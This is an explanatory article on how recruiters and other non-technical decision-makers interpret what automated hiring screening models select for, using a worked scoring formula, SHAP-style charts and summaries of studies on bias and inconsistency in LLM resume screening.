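# How Non-Technical Decision-Makers Understand What Automated Screening Models Select For

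## Screening models and the people who rely on them

A screening model is software that scores, ranks or filters people so that only some go on to the next stage of a selection process. Employers use these models to choose which job applicants to interview, and universities, lenders and child welfare agencies use them for similar purposes. The decision-makers who act on the output are usually recruiters, managers, admissions officers or caseworkers, and few of them have technical training. Langer and König observe in *Introducing a Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Opacity* that people in human resources seldom know any programming, although their work now requires them to judge when to follow a system's recommendation. To do that, they need some idea of what the model selects for. Vendors offer charts, scores and written reasons to explain this, but how often these succeed is an open question.

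Nobody has a good count of how common screening models are. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, write that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter and rank candidates. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a paper on CV screening in Japan, cites figures that 45% of companies in the United States and 43% in Japan use AI tools in hiring. The two papers' figures probably measure different things, and none of them gives the share of applicants whose chances depend on a score.

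### From application to shortlist

A screening model starts from information about a person, such as years of experience, a licence, the words of a CV, or the answers in a recorded interview. Each piece of information that the model uses is a factor (technical papers say "feature"). The model turns the factors into an output, which may be a number, a yes or no, or a place in an order. The employer then needs a rule for acting on the output. With a threshold, everyone above a certain score goes through, so an applicant's result depends only on their own score. With a ranking, the top ten or top fifty go through, so a score that succeeds one month can fail the next if the other applicants are stronger.

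Commercial systems usually chain several such steps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes software that turns the employer's request into a list of requirements, retrieves a pool of candidates, removes those who fail fixed conditions, and ranks the rest into a shortlist. An early mistake limits every later step, since even a perfect ranking cannot include a qualified person whom the retrieval step missed. A recruiter who opens the shortlist does not see the people excluded earlier.

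The simplest screening models are hand-written rules. *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers. Its *Key findings* describe "kill questions" that applicants can answer only with yes or no, such as whether they have the right to work in the country. The wrong answer ends the application, under a rule that anyone at the company can read.

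Other models learn from past decisions. Developers supply records of earlier applicants with an outcome for each, and the software finds which factors went with that outcome. The outcome the model learns to predict is its target. Langer and König give the example of a system trained on old job interviews and the interviewers' ratings. Such a system predicts interviewers' ratings, which may have little to do with who later did the job well. Records of behaviour on job platforms have a similar weakness, because a model trained on applications cannot distinguish between the reasons a person did not apply. Zhao and Wei point out that the advertisement may never have reached them, or they may not have wanted the job, thought their chances poor, or been unsuitable.

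The newest kind of screening model is a general-purpose language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, which is given a job description and a CV and asked for a verdict. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and public agencies use these models without modification, though they concede that business secrecy rules out reliable statistics. Older software often matched keywords in the two documents. A language model can recognise the same qualification in different words, but its answers also depend on how the question is asked. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 constructed CVs for 14 jobs, asking for the judgment in six forms: yes or no, a grade, a numerical score, an assessment of each qualification, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of several. Numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualifications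 better than yes-or-no answers. When the models chose between two candidates, the order in which the CVs appeared affected the choice, although no employer would intend it as a criterion.

A single product may contain all of these. In one day, an applicant can pass a kill question, get a place in a learned ranking, and then have a language model write a paragraph about them for the recruiter.

### A model small enough to check by hand

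Suppose an employer scores applicants with this formula:

**Score = 40 + 3 × years of experience − 2 × months of employment gap + 10 if certified**

The employer invites everyone who scores 60 or more to interview. Ben has eight years of experience, a ten-month gap and a certificate. His score is 40 + 24 − 20 + 10 = 54, so the employer rejects him.

A manager may have chosen the numbers in the formula, or software may have fitted them to a few thousand old applications, with "invited to interview" as the target. The arithmetic is identical, but the minus 2 means something different in each case. If a manager chose it, it is a policy, and one can ask the manager to defend it. If software fitted it, it reflects how earlier recruiters treated people with gaps, for reasons that perhaps nobody recorded. The gap may also be a proxy, a factor that carries information about something else, such as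 an applicant's sex. It is hard to say exactly what the model "selects for" because the word "criterion" has several senses.

A global explanation describes how the model treats people in general. The formula is a global explanation, and so is the sentence "experience and a certificate raise the score, and gaps lower it", although it leaves out the amounts. A local explanation gives the reasons for one person's result. For example, Ben's gap lowered his score by 20 points, and he finished six points short.

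An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. If the recruiter's screen showed the comment "Ben has little leadership experience," it might sound reasonable and even be true, but it would be unfaithful because the formula contains no factor for leadership. Anyone can catch this when the formula has only three factors. A language model has no such formula to check the comment against, and Roy and colleagues found that the models' decisions and stated justifications often diverged. Their check only compared the decisions and justifications with the CV and the rules in force, so it could not establish what had happened inside the model.

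Langer and König give a reason to doubt that everybody should use formulas like Ben's and print them in full. Following earlier work, they trace opacity to three sources: the complexity of the system, deliberate secrecy, and the reader's lack of training. Printing a short formula addresses the first two, but it does not help a reader who does not know what a weight is. They note that even linear regression, the statistical technique that produces formulas of this type, can be opaque to people with no background in statistics.

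### Understanding, and the feeling of it

Objective understanding is how well a person answers questions about the model that have right answers. The easiest are factual, such as whether a certificate raises the score or by how many points a month's gap lowers it. A person can often answer these by repeating the explanation, so they are a weak test of understanding.

In a more demanding test, the person predicts the model's output for a new applicant. An applicant with six years of experience, no gap and no certificate scores 40 + 18 = 58 and is not invited, which may surprise a reader who had learned only that gaps lower the score. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the technical name for this task, forward simulation, and pairs it with a reverse task in which the person changes one factor to change the model's output.

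Researchers can also ask people to explain the model in their own words. The answers are laborious to grade, but they reveal mistakes that multiple-choice questions miss. Someone who correctly understands that gaps lower the score may report that the model "looks for committed people", although the formula only counts months. This is over-reading, which means drawing a conclusion that a true explanation does not support.

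Subjective understanding is how well people feel they understand the model, and researchers measure it with ratings. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of explanations for credit decisions, measured both subjective and objective understanding in the same participants. They answered ten questions about two applicants they had not seen before, then rated on a seven-point scale whether the explanation was easy to understand and detailed enough. Measuring the two separately is useful because they can differ. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people's ratings of their own understanding held up better than their predictions did as the explanations became less accurate.

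### What appears on the screen

Few recruiters see the formula behind a screening model. According to the ICO's chapter on *Meaningful human involvement*, a common output is a suitability or "fit" score, which hiring managers usually review on a dashboard. Recruiters set weights beforehand for qualities such as adaptability or resourcefulness. In one of the ICO's case studies, the tool sorts candidates into red, amber and green and keeps their full answers available. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator considers those red rejections automated decisions even though a manager makes the final click, and that classification has legal consequences. The employers spoke to the ICO voluntarily, outside any audit, so its evidence may well miss the worst practice.

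*Better Together* (2025) describes an interviewing system from the recruitment platform micro1. Candidates talk with a language model for 30 to 40 minutes. The recruiter then gets a rating for each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", a total score from 0 to 100, an automated proctoring score, and a link to the video and transcript. Recruiters mostly do not use the link, so in practice they judge candidates by the ratings.

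The charity Privacy International posed as an ordinary customer to find out how much a recruiter can learn from such a display, and published the results in July 2026 as *Humanless Resources?*. In January and February, its staff opened free trial accounts on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to the *Technical Annex*, they posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members applied to every advertisement, each using the same CV every time, based on their real career.

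Both tools gave different scores to identical copies of the same CV. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal CV and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist CV. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications a 28% match. But when the testers submitted a CV that ChatGPT had written for the technologist job, Manatal's results for identical copies included both 55% and 78%.

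A spread of that size matters because employers can act on the score. Talenteria let them attach automatic consequences to it, and the testers set theirs so that a score under 6 meant rejection and a score from 6 to 9 meant an interview. The legal CV had scored on both sides of that line, so the legal officer's result was partly luck, whereas Ben's score is 54 every time. A recruiter who sees only one score for a candidate cannot tell whether luck affected it. When the testers switched the rule on, the system also filed applications inconsistently. It sent two technologist applications that scored 2.83 to the reject folder, but not others with exactly the same score. Privacy International suspected a technical fault.

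Both platforms printed reasons with their scores. One Talenteria summary for the legal officer noted less than three years of relevant experience, below the seven-year mark for a higher score, and a lack of depth in human rights and legal advocacy. The score was 7 out of 10, enough for an interview under the testers' rule, so the recruiter sees a mostly critical summary beside a passing score. In Ben's case, one can trace the "minus 20" to the "ten-month gap", but neither platform explained how its reasons related to its score.

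The testers also changed a requirement on Manatal to ask for proficiency in any official language of the United Nations. The legal officer's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV named no language qualification. Privacy International correctly treats the increase as unexplained. Manatal may have counted English, which is an official UN language and presumably the language of the CV. But a recruiter would have to guess this, and the guess would still not explain why the match rose by ten points.

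On both platforms, the CVs written by ChatGPT outscored those written by people, even though the ChatGPT CVs had bracketed placeholders where a degree should have been. Talenteria (2026) replied that its system does not favour CVs written by AI, and that a CV tailored to the wording of a job description may look better aligned because more of its terms match. That is plausible, and because ChatGPT had worked from the advertisement, the test cannot separate the effect of AI authorship from that of borrowed wording. The distinction matters little to the recruiter. If echoing the advertisement raises the score, it makes a person more likely to pass and is therefore a selection criterion, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

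In one case the written reason was useful because it was specific enough for someone to disagree with, unlike the match scores. Talenteria let employers set screening questions with expected answers, and the testers asked which programming languages the applicant knew. An answer that included C++, Python, JavaScript and Rust got one star out of four and the label "No match". The written reason was that Java and C# were missing and that some of the languages named were not on the expected list. Privacy International thought this was a silly way to judge a programmer.

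This evidence comes from two products, two jobs and a handful of CVs, and some of it is already out of date. Talenteria says it has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family, that it now extracts more specific criteria from each job description, and that recruiters can override the match score. Manatal did not respond. It is not known whether the scores are still inconsistent. Talenteria also says it releases a new version about once a month, so what a recruiter has learned about the model by April may no longer be true in June.

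### Feeling in charge

In *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), recruiters who used generative AI (systems that produce text and other content) overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. The study is based on interviews of about an hour each with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, held between September and December 2025. One said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Another likened the tool that did her first round of screening to a filter that saved her time, and said she did not necessarily have to double-check whom it removed.

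One senior recruiter uses an AI agent that approves about 15% of applicants. She said she could "almost blindly" move those people on to interview and still felt in control, because she remained responsible and the bot would do only what she told it to do. She is right that she will get the blame, but her confidence that the bot does only what she tells it to is a belief about how the model works, and she gave no sign of having tested it.

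Surati and colleagues found that AI often shaped hiring before any decision came up. One director of recruitment uses Google's Gemini to transcribe his conversation with the hiring manager, sort it into themes, and write the interview questions and the rubrics for judging answers. His team changes little afterwards. He also said that his company does not use AI for real hiring decisions. Others paste AI summaries of interviews into the candidate's file. The full transcripts exist, but one interviewee said people very rarely go back to them. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because people make the final choice using criteria and summaries that a language model drafted.

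Recruiters in an earlier study were less relaxed. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed 15 recruiters and HR professionals in the summer of 2020 and found that poor control over the matches and distrust of the underlying data could put people off software for finding candidates. Two small studies of different generations of tools are not enough to establish a trend. The difference may arise because people more easily recognize someone else's choices in a ranked list of strangers than in a tidy rubric with their own company's name at the top.

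The interviews are limited evidence. All the participants already used generative AI in hiring and described their habits from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. Interviews also cannot show how many hires would have gone differently with a human-written rubric. In one example of the process failing, the director who relies on Gemini recalled that his team used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it, did not notice that the seventh item did not belong, and ranked candidates inappropriately as a result.

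## What a model can be said to select for

Anyone who read that AI-generated rubric could have caught the stray seventh item, but much of what decides a screening result is not written down anywhere. A recruiter who asks what a model selects for could also mean what the employer asked for, what outcome the software learned to predict, which factors move the score, what would have changed one applicant's result, or what sort of people get through. The answers can all be different for the same model.

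### Five answers for one formula

The formula that rejected Ben adds points for experience and a certificate, subtracts points for gaps, and has a cutoff of 60. Suppose the employer advertised for "reliable, experienced technicians" and software fitted the formula's numbers to old applications.

The stated criteria are the qualities that someone at the employer wrote down or asked the vendor for, here reliability and experience. The formula counts experience, but it has no factor for reliability unless the gap stands in for it, which nobody has checked. The certificate is not in the advertisement, but the formula gives it more weight than three years of experience.

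The target here is whether past recruiters invited the applicant, so a model that predicted it perfectly would copy those recruiters' decisions, including their mistakes. The employer would presumably rather know who will do the job well. However, *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) explains that developers often cannot observe the outcome they care about and predict a stand-in, such as medical costs in place of health. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) calls the mismatch between the outcome and its stand-in a "construct gap". Job performance ratings would only partly close this gap, because the employer has no ratings for people it didn't hire.

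Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured target is harder to detect than other kinds, partly because the usual accuracy check compares the model's predictions with that same target. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, tested a scoring model sold by their employer, the hiring software company Eightfold, on roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. They counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job. The model scored a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general-purpose language model. This is good evidence that the model predicts whom employers choose, but it doesn't show who was good at the job. If the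 recruiters could see the scores when they chose, some of the agreement would also be circular.

Each weight is the amount its factor changes the score when the others stay the same: 3 points a year, minus 2 a month, and 10 for the certificate. The weights describe the formula exactly, but their size does not show how much a factor matters among real applicants. If every applicant has a certificate, its 10 points do not affect the ranking. If experience ranges from zero to twenty years, it can put two applicants 60 points apart even though its weight is only 3.

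Flipping changes are those that would move a particular person across the cutoff. Ben needs six more points, so three fewer months of gap or two more years of experience would be enough. The uncertified applicant with no gap, who scored 58, would pass with a certificate or one more year of experience. The rule about gaps is the most natural explanation of Ben's rejection, but it has nothing to do with the other applicant's. A later section covers what-if explanations, which describe flipping changes.

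The pattern of who passes is a comparison between people who pass and people who do not, on any characteristic, whether or not the model uses it. It depends on who applies as well as on the formula. If the employer advertises only at a college where every student earns the certificate, everyone who passes will have one, even if the formula gives it no weight.

### How sex affects a formula that leaves it out

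Suppose that the women who apply have an average gap of nine months and the men three, and that the two groups have the same average experience and hold certificates at the same rate. Because the score is a sum, the difference between the average scores is the difference in each factor's average, multiplied by its weight:

**Women's average − men's average = 3 × 0 − 2 × (9 − 3) + 10 × 0 = −12**

Women score 12 points lower on average, a difference equal to the effect of four years of experience. The model does not use sex as an input, but at least one of its inputs acts as a proxy for it.

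The averages do not determine how many women pass. In a pool where everyone has eight years of experience and a certificate, the score is 74 − 2 × the gap in months, and anyone with a gap of up to seven months gets an interview. If every woman has a gap of nine months, none passes, but if half have no gap and half have a gap of eighteen months, half pass. The average difference from the men is 12 points in both cases.

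The weight on gaps may have started as a penalty for being a woman. Suppose, for simplicity, that the old records contain ratings from recruiters who ignored gaps but marked every woman down by 12 points, and that the developers then delete sex from the records. If all the men had three-month gaps and all the women had nine-month gaps, the software would set the weight at −2 points a month, so the women's six extra months would carry the whole 12-point penalty.

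Real groups overlap, so the transfer is usually partial. With equal numbers of men and women, and a standard deviation of *s* months within each group, the fitted weight is −18 ÷ (9 + *s*²), which is −2 when *s* is 0 and −1 when *s* is 3. Men with long gaps lose points because of a prejudice against women, while women without gaps partly escape it. A manager who reads the formula sees only a rule about gaps, which might look like a sensible policy.

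Free text is harder to check than a gap, which is a number that someone can find and question. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine language models on 620 constructed CVs that had their identifying fields removed and all listed the same language skills. The models could still recover ethnicity from the remaining prose at an overall rate of 0.757. A model that can infer ethnicity does not necessarily use it to choose candidates, but deleting names does not prevent it from doing so.

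### Two models that surprised their owners

The best early example comes from university admissions. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a computer program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. A member of staff wrote it to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview and to make the choices more consistent. He studied how the selection panel made its choices, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

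The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview for this reason alone. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986, and according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the school accepted that the allegations were proven. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained.

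Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected existing bias. It worked very well by its author's measure, which was agreement with the panel. The bias surprised people because they had treated a copy of the panel's past decisions as a neutral version of them.

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

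Amazon's engineers neutralised those terms, but the models used some 50,000 terms, and the team could not be sure that none of the others had the same effect. Common programming skills had little influence on the ratings. Verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the ratings, although no employer would list the use of these verbs as a requirement in a job advertisement.

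Dastin's sources said that Amazon's tool, usually discussed as an example of sexism, also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The account relies on five anonymous sources and does not specify what the models were trained to predict, so outsiders cannot tell whether they learned to predict hiring or only resemblance to earlier applicants. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

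### When the stated criteria are a prompt

An employer that screens with a general-purpose language model writes its criteria in the prompt. The prompt that Anzenberg and colleagues used for comparison lists six, including relevant experience, skills and seniority, and forbids, in capital letters, judgments based on race or sex. The developers did not train the model to predict who gets a job, so it has no hiring target in the usual sense. It also has no short list of weights to print, so researchers have to change one thing at a time in a CV and see how the score changes.

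In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested how each factor in a freelancer's profile affects a model's hiring score at the French freelance marketplace Malt. They wrote 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education, name and a few other factors, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Malt uses, then rated the chance of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a ten-point scale. Because the factors varied independently, the average change in score when one factor changes shows that factor's effect.

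| Change from a fully matching profile | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience where the client asks for five | −2.25 |
| No history on the platform | −1.2 |
| Clearly different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's €400 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
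| Female or Arabic-sounding name | Close to zero |

Most of this would reassure a client, but the effect of the daily rate is surprising. Freelancers lost points for low rates as well as high ones. One of the model's comments was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", but every profile stated the person's experience, and the rate was unrelated to it in this data. Some human clients may reason the same way. Hoffmann and colleagues propose to test this but have not yet done so.

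A simple weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so in this setting the model behaved much like the formula that rejected Ben. The weights changed when the researchers asked for a ranking of three profiles instead of separate scores. Skills became by far the largest influence, experience and reputation counted for less, and names and education counted for more. (The paper prints the same prompt for both tasks, probably by mistake, so the wording of the ranking request is unclear.) For writers of web content, female names lowered the average score. A list of weights therefore applies only to a particular model, prompt, task and job.

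What a model selects for can also differ between its outputs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models work records that were identical except for male or female names, pronouns and descriptive phrases. The male versions got salary estimates 1% to 3% higher, but their lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly towards management. An employer that checked only the job lists would have thought that sex hardly mattered.

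### Whether the better CV wins

Weights show what changes a score, but an employer also wants to know whether the model ranks the stronger applicant higher. This is hard to test because people disagree about who is stronger. Castleman and colleagues avoided the problem by constructing pairs in which one CV had every relevant qualification of the other plus one, two or three more. They started from 186 real job descriptions and tested nine models, which could choose either CV or decline to choose.

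When the CVs differed by three qualifications, five of the nine models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. When they differed by only one, accuracy ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4, depending partly on which language model had written the CVs. This harder case probably matters more, because applicants for competitive jobs tend to be similarly qualified. The models were also slightly less accurate when the CVs differed in soft skills, such as curiosity (81%), than when they differed in educational credentials (85%).

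For most of the models, more than 80% of the errors were refusals to choose. A recruiter who sees a refusal can read the two CVs, but a wrong choice looks the same as a right one. Many products, however, do not allow refusals. On equally qualified pairs, where refusing was the correct answer, most of the models still picked someone more than 10% of the time.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models may well improve on them. But accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on real CVs, and real applicants seldom differ so neatly. If one has a certificate and another has experience, this kind of test cannot determine which should be selected.

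A difference between CVs can also change a model's score without changing its decision. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72 to 59.5. When asked for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. Its yes-or-no answers corresponded best to a cutoff score of 53, while those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro corresponded best to 73. An employer that switched between the models and kept its old cutoff would unintentionally change its standard.

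### Wording, layout and order

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of errors software introduces when it extracts text from a file. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Six small language models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

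Changing the presentation altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons. Complete reversals were rarer, because the figures include ties that became preferences, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified by design. The best of the six models put the stronger candidate ahead 78% of the time, yet 30% of its comparisons changed with the presentation. An older keyword-matching method changed its result only 4% of the time, but it put the stronger candidate ahead in just 49% of cases. Consistency alone is therefore a poor reason to trust a screening model. All six language models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be more consistent.

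The order of the CVs also matters, and a recruiter could not easily correct for it. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of CVs in both orders. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found the opposite. They sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical cases to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In rankings of four, the person listed first gained an average of 0.11 places. The effect was small, but at least comparable to any difference by race they measured.

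Some evidence suggests that position bias is fading. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in five languages on multiple-choice questions and on tasks with several documents. Order had a strong effect on small models, a much weaker one on leading models, and almost none on models that reason at length before they answer. The paper lists DeepSeek-V4 among the more robust models, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Roy and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. A model may know the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but it has much less basis for choosing between two CVs that differ by a few lines. Vohra and Ravikiran also switched off extended reasoning where they could, so their results may overstate the effect in products that leave it on.

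### One CV, several results

Even if the same CV can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday, the model can still have a criterion, in the sense of something that makes a person more likely to pass. Suppose that Ben's score varied randomly around 54 with a standard deviation of five points. He would reach the pass mark of 60 about 12% of the time. If his gap were one month shorter, he would average 56 and pass about 21% of the time. The gap still counts against him, but no particular number of months would guarantee him an interview. An applicant who averages 80 would pass almost every time, with or without the extra month.

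Variation between repeated runs matters more for some products than for others. Only 2.48% of the pairs that Hoffmann and colleagues tested got different scores across three runs, with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible. Privacy International got different scores for identical CVs from both of the commercial platforms it tried. An employer can easily check how consistent its own tool is by repeating a request a few times.

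Order effects differ from random variation because they may help the same people every time. A good position is luck if the software shuffles the CVs, but if it lists them by application date or surname, applying early or having a surname that begins with A can become a selection criterion that nobody chose. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the results would remove most of the advantage, but would require more requests to the model.

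Changing the model can change the criteria even if the prompt stays the same. The three OpenAI models used as judges in *AutoScreen-FW* disagreed on the final judgment for 39% of CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models the same instructions and found that the oldest favoured White-sounding names, while the later ones showed either no clear gap or a small one in the other direction. So "what our AI selects for" has no fixed meaning unless the employer specifies the model version, the prompt, the form of the answer and the rule for acting on it.

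### Which answer a decision needs

A manager considering a screening model should first ask what target it was trained to predict. If the target is past invitations to interview, the model can save time, but it cannot be expected to choose better than the people whose decisions it copies. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of target as one of the main technical decisions that vendors make, and one that carries its own risks. A general-purpose language model has no hiring target, so the buyer needs to test whether it favors better-qualified candidates for the employer's own jobs.

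Whoever writes the advertisement or the prompt needs the weights to check them against the stated criteria. In the invented case, this would show that the model gives a lot of weight to the certificate, which the advertisement doesn't mention, and none to reliability, which it does. The stated criteria describe the model poorly, but they are often the only answer a recruiter gets about what it selects for.

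A recruiter deciding whether to overrule a single result needs to know how each factor contributed to it and what the model left out. If Ben spent his ten-month gap caring for a parent, the recruiter can reasonably give back the 20 points, because the formula counts only months. If Ben asks what to do differently, he needs to know which changes would flip the result, limited to those he can still make. He can't shorten a past gap, but he can work for two more years.

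An employer that wants to know whether the tool disadvantages women has to look at who passes, because the formula does not include sex and neither the advertisement nor Ben's result would reveal the 12-point difference. Knowing who passes does not explain the difference, so the employer then has to check the weights to find the gap and the old records to find out why it counts.

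## Charts that show which factors matter

A factor-importance chart is the usual way to show a recruiter how each factor affected Ben's score. It has one bar per factor, which points right if the factor raised the score and left if it lowered it. A longer bar means a larger effect. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, call this by far the most popular way to explain a single prediction, and say it is popular partly because it seems simple. But the length of a bar depends on choices that the chart doesn't show.

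### One rejection, two charts

Each bar measures a difference between the person and some reference. For a model that adds up its factors, as Ben's does, the calculation is:

**Contribution = weight × (the person's value − the reference value)**

The reference is usually the average of some group. Suppose the average applicant has five years of experience and a six-month gap, and half the applicants are certified, which counts as 0.5. These averages give a score of 40 + 15 − 12 + 5 = 48. The applicants the employer invites average seven years of experience and a two-month gap, 80% are certified, and their average score is 65.

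| Factor | Ben | Against the average applicant | Against the average invited applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 8 years | 3 × (8 − 5) = +9 | 3 × (8 − 7) = +3 |
| Employment gap | 10 months | −2 × (10 − 6) = −8 | −2 × (10 − 2) = −16 |
| Certificate | Yes (1) | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = +5 | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = +2 |
| Score | 54 | 48 + 6 | 65 − 11 |

Both charts are correct, but they would give a recruiter different impressions of Ben. In the first, he is an above-average candidate whose experience more than makes up for his gap, and it is hard to see why he failed. In the second, the gap alone almost explains his rejection. The earlier statement that the gap lowered his score by 20 points was based on a third reference, an applicant with no gap. The same ten months can therefore appear as −8, −16 or −20, depending on the reference.

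The choice of reference can also reverse the direction of a bar. An applicant with six years of experience gets +3 in the first chart and −3 in the second. Someone with a two-month employment gap gets +8 in the first chart because the gap is four months shorter than average. A recruiter who sees "employment gap: +8" could easily conclude that the model rewards gaps.

The second chart better explains why Ben was turned down, because it compares him with people who passed. But a long bar does not prove that a factor decided the result. An applicant with a bar of −16 still passes if their total score is 90, while a bar of −4 is enough to fail someone who scores 58. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that the raw size of contributions did not identify which decisions had changed. The auditing tool it proposes therefore alters the factors that act as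 proxies for protected characteristics, such as sex, and checks whether the decision changes.

### Models that do more than add

Suppose another employer's model starts everyone at 40 and gives 20 points for a certificate, but only to people with at least five years of experience. Amira has both and scores 60. The reference applicant has neither and scores 40. There is no obvious way to divide the 20 points between Amira's two bars, because the split depends on which factor we add first. If we start from the reference applicant and add the certificate first, the score stays at 40, and adding the experience then brings all 20 points. If we add the experience first, the certificate brings all 20.

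The standard solution comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its players, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to explain models under the name SHAP. The method takes the factors in every possible order, records how much the output changes when each one comes in, and averages the changes. Amira's certificate brings 0 points in one order and 20 in the other, so its bar is +10, and so is the bar for her experience. In symbols, the contribution of factor *i* is:

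**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]**

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. v(S) is the model's average output when the factors in *S* have the person's own values and the others have values from the reference group. |S| is the number of factors in *S*. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. For Amira's certificate there are two sets, the empty one and the one containing experience. Each has a share of ½, so the result is ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10.

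Contributions calculated this way always add up to the difference between the person's output and the reference output. When the model is a plain weighted sum, the order makes no difference and the long formula reduces to the short one used for Ben (Thackshanaramana, 2026, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*).

Amira's bars do not show what would happen if her circumstances changed. Each is 10 points long, but she would lose 20 points without the certificate. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because each additional factor doubles the number of sets, and 30 factors give more than a billion. Software therefore often works from a sample, so the bars are estimates, but Collaris and colleagues note that none of the usual charts displays the uncertainty.

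### A large weight can matter little

A factor-importance chart can also describe the model as a whole. One common method takes the size of each factor's contribution for every applicant, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and averages the sizes. Suppose that applicants differ from the mean by two years of experience, five months of gap and 0.5 of a certificate on average. The overall importances in the formula that rejected Ben are then:

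- Experience: 3 × 2 = 6
- Employment gap: 2 × 5 = 10
- Certificate: 10 × 0.5 = 5

The certificate has the largest weight but the shortest bar, and the gap has the smallest weight but the longest bar. Many experiments have nonetheless presented weights to people as if they measured importance. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, describes a linear model's coefficient, or weight, as "a direct measure of feature importance". That is true only when the factors are on comparable scales. If the employer recorded gaps in years instead of months, the weight on gaps would change from −2 to −24, making it the largest of the three, but the contributions and every applicant's score would stay the same.

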